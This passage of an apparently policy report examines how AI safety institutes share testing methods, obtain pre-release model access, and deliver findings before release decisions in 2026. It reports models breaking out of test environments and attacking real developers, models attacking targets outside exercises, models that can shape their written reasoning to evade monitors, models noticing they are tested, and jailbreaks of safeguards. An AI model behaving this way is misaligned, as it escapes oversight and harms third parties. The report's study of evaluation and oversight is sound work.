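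For comparison, the average gap between the two agents was 23 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a disagreement rate of 41% changes a pass rate by less than 41 points. But most of the errors made the agents look safer than the human annotators judged them. If a regulator set a minimum pass rate without specifying the scorer, two competent institutes could disagree about whether the same model met it.

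The definition of a pass also affected the scores. For the vague or risky requests, an agent failed if it could not operate the tools. Tasks that annotators could not assess because of technical faults still counted in the total used to calculate the pass rate. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low score therefore reflects both unsafe behaviour and a lack of skill, and a more skilful agent could score higher without becoming more cautious.

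Other differences in method had little effect. South Korea's institute ran one model five times at each of eleven settings of "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, and found no significant difference. In the multilingual exercise, repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough for the institutes to use a single run. They also had only one run for each combination of model and language in the main agent test, where a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three of the 156 tasks.

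The right answer can also depend on local law. Canada's annotators assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user would not have been wrong there.

These results are a good reason to agree on methods, but they could not have helped anyone decide whether to release a model. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were already public, and the reports on the last two exercises do not match scores to named models. The institutes also seldom ran the same test independently. In the multilingual exercise, only Australia and Japan repeated part of Singapore's work, each in one language. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how scorers differ than of whether two institutes, starting from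 scratch, would reach the same conclusion about a model.

### What the members agree on

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the best-practice document from Seoul by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and check that the test measures it.

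On comparisons between models, the advice separates scoring from prompting. Evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but they need not always give every model the same prompt. If the aim is to learn what a model can do at its best, a prompt that happens to suit a rival will underestimate it. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called capability elicitation, and it creates a risk of its own. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompts until the score rises may only have fitted them to those particular questions. The document therefore recommends dividing the test items into separate sets:

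- two to five items for first experiments
- roughly 70–80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at before then.

The document also advises evaluators to keep full logs, record which company served the model and note whether its safeguards were on. They should watch for models that cheat, for example by looking up the answers online, and for signs that a model has noticed it is being tested. They should run several trials per item and, if an AI model does the scoring, check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Vij and colleagues had called for repeated runs and for stress-testing automated judges, so the guidance seems to reflect some lessons of the exercises, although the members name an American draft as the most important text they built on.

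### What they leave open

The document does not cover safeguard tests, agent evaluations, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. These omissions matter for the decisions described earlier. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a way around the model's safeguards and centred on what the resulting outputs meant. An official consulting the Network's guidance that month would have found no answer to either question. Automated tests are still a reasonable subject for a first document, because new evaluators are likely to run them first.

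Even within its scope, the members have not settled whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice. They also lack a reliable way to measure whether a model has recognised that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement reached in San Diego and five unresolved questions. By July, members had written papers on three of the five. Singapore discussed how to test a complete system rather than the model inside it. Canada argued for openness about aims and methods, but also for withholding details that could aid misuse, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform and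 what result would change that decision. This is probably the most useful advice in the series for an adviser without a vote.

One of the other two questions is whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured capability could lead to real harm. Without one, a government knows that a model scored 70% on a cyber test but not whether that is a reason to delay its release. The members agree much more on how to measure capabilities than on when a capability is cause for concern.

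### Which members can test on their own

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. They distinguish the authority to design a test from control over the computing power and model access needed to run it.

| Member | Exercises led, in whole or part | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
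| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Singapore and the UK did most of the work. Kenya's role grew from scoring answers in Kiswahili to writing new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring rules. The automated judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring tools.

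Money alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Canada is rich and has no recorded test runs either, though it may have preferred to specialise in languages. Reports may also describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, so missing records do not prove that an institute did nothing. Adan and colleagues want every participant to get direct access to the model and to lead at least one part of the exercise. That would take up the leads' time and reduce their control somewhat, but it would produce the independent repetition that the exercises have mostly lacked.

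The UK's institute has money and publishes its work, but its legal position is weak. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that ministers set it up without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can act on test results itself.

### The US institute in 2026

The US institute's troubles affect the whole Network, because most of the leading developers are American. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the institute, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now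 fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

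Both readings could be right. White House offices asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6, so a tester who reports to the White House may get a hearing from the people who make such requests. Reporting there would also make it harder to deliver an unwelcome finding. The evidence for the arrangement is thin, since both sources are anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The arrangement also seems to have come after the publications stopped, so it can't easily explain why they stopped. For a foreign institute, the lack of publications is the more immediate problem. It may still learn results in private, but it can't cite an unpublished American test to its own government or check how the Americans reached their conclusion.

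### Has the United States withdrawn?

Rost writes that the Network has weakened because the United States withdrew from joint testing, and that its coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The records partly support this. The US institute co-led the pilot in 2024. Its only recorded contribution to the second exercise was input on the cybersecurity analysis, and it took no part in the third.

The records do not show that the United States withdrew from the Network. An American representative attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, the same month as the third exercise. In December the US institute hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that the institute would keep advocating "U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions (NIST 2026). In July 2026 the best-practice document and the British account of the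 Seoul meeting both listed the United States as a member.

The members built their guidance on an American draft from this same institute. NIST had said in February that the consensus emerging from San Diego reflected many of the institute's own efforts. So the United States stopped taking part in joint tests but continued to shape the common methods. It is unknown whether it would join another exercise, because Adan and colleagues found none after July 2025. The United States could still work with individual partners outside the Network's tests. For instance, American and British testers both attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

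### Shared methods as influence

The case for working through the Network is that its technical standards could shape national law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that most standards are voluntary but can become binding if lawmakers refer to them in regulation. A small group of like-minded institutes can also move faster than the International Organization for Standardization, which typically revises its standards every five years. But the resulting standards have less legitimacy because countries outside the group had no part in writing them.

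The EU can turn a shared method into a decision most directly, because its AI Office can use the Network's methods in its own evaluations. The office has also written for the Network's series on open questions, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which is close to what the Network recommends. This does not show that the Network influenced the code, because the best-practice document cites the code as an existing text.

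The Network influences decisions less directly in Washington. Foreign members can persuade their American colleagues of a better way to score a test, but those colleagues would then have to persuade the National Security Agency, which applies the classified cyber threshold. Most of the documented influence so far has gone the other way, from the American draft to the Network's guidance.

The Network's joint testing since July 2025 can fairly be called nominal. Its work on methods has achieved more, producing an agreed text despite the turmoil at the US institute. But that text contains nothing about any particular model, and there is no sign yet that an authority has used it in a decision, which is unsurprising after only a few months. The planned guidance on agents will be a better test of how useful this work is to governments. Scorers in the Network's own exercise disagreed most about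 agents, and officials are already making decisions about models whose risks depend on what they can do as agents.

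## Getting access to a model before release

The Network's members can compare methods on models that are already public. But an institute that wants to inform a release decision usually needs pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it. A foreign institute needs that permission from the developer and, in practice, from the government of the country where the developer is based. It must also accept terms on how it protects the model, what it keeps confidential and what it may publish.

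### Permission from the company and from its government

AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change this. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers agreed to pre-release testing, but a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that AISI could not get access to some companies' models (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused.

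In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Developers do have reasons to grant early access. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, gave much the same reason when the company signed agreements with the American and British institutes in May 2026. An institute that can only repeat public benchmarks has less to offer a developer in return.

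The developer's home government can stop a willing company from sharing a model. The clearest way is to require an export licence, as the US Commerce Department did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Washington can also act informally. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government now approves the lists of partners who receive restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House calls participation voluntary, but a company that clears its customers with officials will probably also ask them before sending a model to a foreign government.

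The American review covers only "closed" models, which developers keep under their control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Anyone can download and test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release.

### Security, confidentiality and publication

Security terms matter because testers may hold a more dangerous version of a model than the public will ever see. AISI had a serious failure in July 2026, when AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 got onto the open internet during a cyber evaluation and targeted two real software developers. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of a security alert, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It found no resulting harm and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network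 controls. A developer or home government could reasonably ask to see these controls before sharing the next model.

Technical methods might make the terms easier to agree on. In March 2026 the American institute began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

The UK government also keeps the list of models that AISI can test confidential. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 3 model before deployment, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March he gave a similar answer about xAI's Grok, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Companies may insist on this secrecy, but it makes it hard for Parliament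 to notice when AISI loses access.

The terms on publishing test results seem looser once a model is on sale. AISI published detailed results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### Levels of access

Pre-release access can mean anything from an ordinary user account to a look at the company's internal records.

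| Level of access | What the tester receives | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The product with its safeguards on | Whether users can get past the safeguards | How dangerous the model is if they fail |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | The same model without some or all of its protections | The model's underlying capabilities | How well the released product resists misuse |
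| Internal information | Records of the model's reasoning, or details of how the company built and protected it | Why the model behaved as it did | Anything the company chooses not to share |

Before Fable 5 launched, AISI attacked its safeguards to test the protections that users would meet. For capability tests, developers often switch such protections off. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that companies frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. In its July tests, AISI used Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the companies' classifiers off.

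AISI also disabled the safeguards when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. Such a test shows roughly what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections. OpenAI pointed out in response that the public version has stricter safeguards and that wider cyber access requires an extra security check. AISI's findings and OpenAI's response can both be true, so an adviser has to state the level of access alongside the result. Otherwise, a minister could mistake what an unprotected model can do for the risk from the product on sale.

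Testers can learn things from a record of a model's reasoning that they can't learn from its actions alone. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation and studied the model's reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A tester who saw only the attacks might have attributed them entirely to confusion about the simulation.

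The AI Security Institute (AISI) also says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which it uses to support the companies' decisions about safety. American testers' agreements with developers go further in one respect by allowing tests in classified environments with staff from several agencies. A foreign institute would presumably need separate permission to join those tests.

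### The agreements behind the access

The British and American institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024. They agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. Access to models would have been the most valuable part for Britain, since the leading developers are American.

Each institute also makes its own agreements with companies. The US institute's arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios that they were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before and after release. These agreements build on earlier partnerships, which officials renegotiated to match Commerce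 Secretary Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

Microsoft signed with AISI at the same time. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Google and xAI also agreed to British testing, but it describes only Microsoft's terms. Microsoft and AISI will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. The table combines these agreements with what is publicly known about AISI's tests.

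| Developer | Agreement with the US institute | Known access for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024, since updated | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before release |
| Anthropic | 2024, since updated | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Gemini 3 before release; Gemini 4 Argon under test in October 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | A research agreement; no model named |
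| xAI | May 2026 | Reported agreement; no terms or model named |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which AISI describes as an expansion of their earlier work. A research agreement does not necessarily entitle AISI to access the company's next model.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model had relaxed safeguards, and the company offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group it formed after the first Mythos model. In its announcement, Anthropic limited access to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

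AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for pre-release evaluation, although similar organisations in the United States received the model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

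At about the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. The Cabinet Office cited the test as proof that AISI still worked closely with developers, as did AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, but wrote that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

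Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that by 9 September people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models. That day, while AISI was still waiting for access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a different institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

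On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to review the models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official explained that the developers were American and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

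Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) treated the request as AISI's second setback that month. It is unclear, though, whether AISI had already tested any of those three models. AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra a few days later (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), so the request evidently did not stop it from publishing work it had already done.

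The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give AISI models before release, according to a Reuters account of the story in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan for the reversal (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*).

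The next day, Narayan confirmed in a speech reported by The Indian Express that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives reach the breakthrough, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Neither account of the speech gives a written agreement or a duration for the new arrangement.

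### How much of the story is certain

The evidence for the American request comes largely from unnamed sources. Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on enikos.gr. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies refused to comment and the White House did not reply, according to Stan. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. There is much better evidence that it lost access to that model, from both Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter.

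It is less clear who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Politico's report suggests that Anthropic was following the government's request, but gives no date for the request, and the company may have restricted the model on its own. This matters because an institute seeking access can offer a reluctant developer better security or useful tests, but may need a minister to resolve a government's objection.

The official's claim of a consistent policy is also hard to check. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been among "a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. AISI later had access to GPT-6 Astra before its launch too. This early access fits the claim only if American agencies finished their reviews first each time. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official suggested,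 or officials applied it unevenly.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. By then AISI had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for 40 days, and there is no public sign that the institute ever received it.

The minister's example was also weak evidence of the reversal, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version. There is still no comparable confirmation for Anthropic's most restricted models.

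### Should the home government go first?

The American official's security argument is stronger than its brief wording suggests. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. If American agencies get it weeks before anyone else, they can repair their own systems while the flaws are still secret. Each additional organisation that holds the model during that time makes a leak more likely, and testers often hold the version without safeguards. Because a leak cannot be undone, it is worse than a short delay in an ally's access, which is easy to make up later.

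Britain's experience supports part of this. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were working to patch them faster. Any government with such a list would want a head start on fixing them. The US government could also cite AISI's loss of control in July, although Anthropic has admitted that agents escaped from its own test environments and breached other organisations.

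The United States can also argue that the companies are American and that it is accountable for what they release. This explains why its agencies should have a say, but it does not by itself show that an ally's test would do harm.

The security argument justifies giving American reviewers a head start with an end date, but no such date is public. If the American review lasts until launch, AISI can only test a model after its release, and foreign advice would be excluded without a formal refusal. AISI could test a model while trusted partners have early access to it, but Mythos 5.1's partners were all American.

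The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The cases support this, since models from American companies had broken into outside systems during tests, and an Australian government website was reportedly among their targets. British agencies also have systems to repair, and they cannot use a model to look for flaws while the US has exclusive access to it.

A delay could also deprive the United States of useful findings. AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and it is much better funded than its American counterpart. But even though risks cross borders, a foreign government may not need early access to the model itself. A prompt warning from American testers would protect Britain against some of those risks. Early access is most valuable when AISI can run a test that the Americans cannot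 run or would not think of.

A head start of a week or two would probably meet much of the American concern and still leave AISI time before launch. It is not known whether the October arrangement works this way. When asked how durable it was, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. The first remark is more informative than the second because ministers rarely gain by admitting that a success may not last.

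### The position of other governments

The EU has the strongest legal position because the Commission can demand access to a model, whereas AISI has to ask. But this power applies only to the European market. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to it.

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have institutes in the Network. Its published exercises don't show any of them testing an unreleased frontier model, though any of the four may have confidential arrangements with developers. Judging by those exercises, Singapore is the best prepared of the four to test a model itself, and Canada would depend most on results from others. Microsoft says it plans to work with more institutes through the Network, which could help all four, but it has not promised them early access.

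Australia opened an AI security centre in 2026, a year after a senior member of staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) visited the country's leaders, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In May the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on evaluation practice and share research findings, according to AISI's announcement, which does not mention sharing models.

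Norway reached a similar understanding on 12 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* sets out plans for AISI and AI Norway to share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, as well as knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations and does not mention access to models.

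Agreements like these can still be useful because a Norwegian official may learn from AISI that a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, even if Norway has no access to the model. However, AISI negotiates its access with developers, and the terms may limit what it can share. Its partners would also stop getting this information if AISI lost access.

Reports of October's reversal mention only Britain. The closest thing other allies have to an assurance is Anthropic's promise to seek wider international access to Mythos 5.1 in coordination with the US government.

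### Signs that access may not last

An institute can easily lose access that has no legal basis. After the June export controls, Oxford researchers warned Parliament that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). A British statute would help with a reluctant developer, because it could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. It would do little about a model sold only in the United States, and it could not override an American export licence. For those cases Britain would need a commitment from the US government, and neither government has published one.

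Access can also end with little or no notice. One peer told the Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice in June. In September, according to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1. An institute that has reserved staff and computing power for a test needs some warning and a reason it can respond to. The public descriptions of the 2026 company agreements include no notice period or duty to explain a refusal. The unpublished terms may include both, so an institute negotiating its own agreement should ask for them.

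Dependence on one developer is easier to spot. AISI still had GPT-6 Astra when it lost access to Mythos 5.1, but an institute that worked only with Anthropic would have had no comparable model to test. Agreements with several American companies help if one of them refuses access, but they help less if the White House intervenes, since its reported request covered two of the three leading US developers at once.

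An institute without early access can partly make up for it by using open-weight models to develop its tests and keep its staff in practice. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Because of this lag, the results will come too late for the release of closed models with similar capabilities.

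## Delivering findings while a release decision is still open

An institute with early access to a model can influence its release only if the findings arrive before the developer or the authority decides. Publication dates are a poor guide to when findings arrived. The UK's AISI published a post about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, already included AISI's main findings on launch day, so OpenAI knew about them before the release.

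The deadline for findings is usually earlier than the launch. For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group used it to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. A finding that comes after such a recommendation can still stop a launch, but only if someone reopens the decision.

### From a result to a judgement of severity

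AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Other AI models simulated the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system.

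These counts alone do not show how serious the problem is. The drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that users can prevent most of this behaviour by stating limits clearly, but many users will not think to do so. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes noticed real errors in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated. AISI reported this uncertainty with the numbers and began follow-up experiments.

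An institute can send the developer only the result, or it can add a recommendation, such as delaying the launch. A result alone is harder to dispute, and the institute does not share the blame if the release goes badly. But an official may not know whether a result such as 12% is alarming. A recommendation makes that clear, although a foreign institute rarely knows enough about the developer's other safeguards to make one with confidence.

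A conditional warning is a good compromise because it lets an advisory body report a risk without taking a position on the release. AISI found that OpenAI's interface often failed to supply summaries of Astra's reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. It warned that if this problem continued after launch, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. OpenAI could check for itself whether the problem continued.

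Knowing how the developer grades severity also helps. OpenAI first assesses how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks, and then how much the jailbreak reduces the model's ability. An institute that runs both checks before reporting can save days of argument. However, the developer's criteria may leave out risks that matter to the institute's own government. Four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but they may have found other weaknesses.

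### Private or public, developer or government first

A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish, so the institute should normally report it to the developer in private. Security researchers do the same with software flaws, then publish them after the repair. In September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explored how far this practice suits AI safeguards. It suits them only partly, because repairs to safeguards may not hold for long. A software company can often fix a specific flaw permanently, but OpenAI describes jailbreaks as "endemic" to AI models.

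General findings about capability are safer to publish, and other governments can use them to prepare. Publication can also pressure a developer that has ignored a private report. But if the institute publishes before launch without permission, the developer may not give it access to the next model.

The institute also has to decide whether to tell the developer or the home government first. The developer can reproduce and fix the problem fastest, which is why OpenAI asks its private testers to submit complete records of their attacks. The home government can restrict a model if the developer refuses to act, and it can protect its own systems in the meantime.

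In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics. The dispute shows the danger of reporting a flaw only to the government, since the developer needs the details to repair it. For most flaws in safeguards, the institute should give the developer the full details first and send the US institute a general notice the same day. If people are already in danger, it should give both of them the full details at once. The access agreement needs to allow these disclosures, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent the institute from warning anyone but the company.

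### Repair, refusal and retest

The developer can respond by fixing the safeguard, limiting access or delaying the launch, or it can release the model unchanged. None of the public descriptions of voluntary testing agreements mentions a duty to respond.

OpenAI did respond in general terms to one group of AISI's findings. Testers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write this reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems without writing any reasoning. AISI concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra did so.

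OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra was harder to monitor. The company released it anyway because other tests suggested that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions. It also extended its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to customers' use of the model. This public explanation gives reasons for the release but does not answer each of AISI's findings. An institute would learn more from a short written answer to every finding, including those the developer decides not to act on.

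After a developer fixes a flaw, the institute that found it should test again and try variations on the reported example, because the developer may have blocked only that example. CAISI took the first of these steps in June, when it compared Anthropic's old and new safeguards. The institute needs access to retest, so its access agreement should not end when it submits its first report.

### When and where to publish

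A summary of the institute's findings in the developer's system card reaches readers on launch day, when most of them are paying attention. But the developer controls the document, including what surrounds the summary. A separate post by the institute can give more detail and shows that the institute can communicate independently of the developer.

AISI reported results for Astra in both the system card and a later post, and the numbers appear to differ. The system card gives a 12% rate, while Constantin's headline about the later post gives 29.2%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, but a minister who saw both would reasonably ask which to use. An institute that updates a result after launch should explain the change next to the new figure.

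### A timetable with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a developer gives its home government a finished model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. The home government's review takes 20 days and a foreign institute's tests take 14. If the tests reveal a flaw, the developer needs five days to repair it and the institute needs three to retest.

If the institute has to wait for the home government, it starts on day 20 and finishes on day 34, four days after release. According to Kelly, the White House reportedly requested this sequence in September 2026. The table shows what happens if the institute starts sooner.

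| Arrangement | Foreign institute's tests | Findings arrive | Repair and retest finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government's review first | Days 20–34 | 4 days after release | Day 42 |
| Home government gets a two-week head start | Days 14–28 | 2 days before release | Day 36 |
| Home government gets a one-week head start | Days 7–21 | 9 days before release | Day 29 |
| Both start together | Days 0–14 | 16 days before release | Day 22 |
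| Institute tests an earlier version, then briefly checks the final one | Ten days before day 0 until day 4, then days 20–24 | 26 days before release, with the check 6 days before | Day 24, if the check confirms the repair |

If the home government gets a two-week head start, the findings arrive in time for the developer to postpone the launch but too late to repair the model before day 30. A one-week head start leaves just enough time to repair and retest it. Starting at the same time is best for the institute, but it puts more copies of an unreleased model in circulation, and the developer has to support two teams at once.

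An institute that has to wait can still improve its chances by running the most important tests first. If it finds a serious flaw on day 24, the developer can finish the repair on day 29, though the repair won't be retested before launch.

A staged release also gives the institute more time. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners 13 days before the public launch. With the same gap here, the partners would get the model on day 30 and the public on day 43. Findings on day 34 would arrive nine days before the public launch, and the developer and the institute could finish the repair and retest with a day to spare. The extra time helps only if the developer is still willing to change its plans after the partners have the model.

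### What an earlier version can miss

AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Testing an earlier version can save weeks, but the model may change afterwards. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its written reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. An institute that tested Astra early in that stage would probably have underestimated the problem.

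An early version may also lack the classifiers, tools and interface that users will get. The institute could then miss a flaw, such as the missing reasoning summaries, or report a weakness that a later safeguard covers. The timetable therefore includes a check of the final version. A home government that insists on going first might also object to sharing an early version, so this option may not avoid the dispute described above.

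Evaluators sometimes get much less than fourteen days. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with Astra, only two of them with high-volume access. Astra rarely misbehaved in its tests, but Apollo said this was not substantial evidence in either direction, partly because the window was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. AISI also had limited time and could not finish testing how easily monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. An institute in that position needs to tell the decision-maker which tests it did not finish, so that nobody takes a missing result as reassurance.

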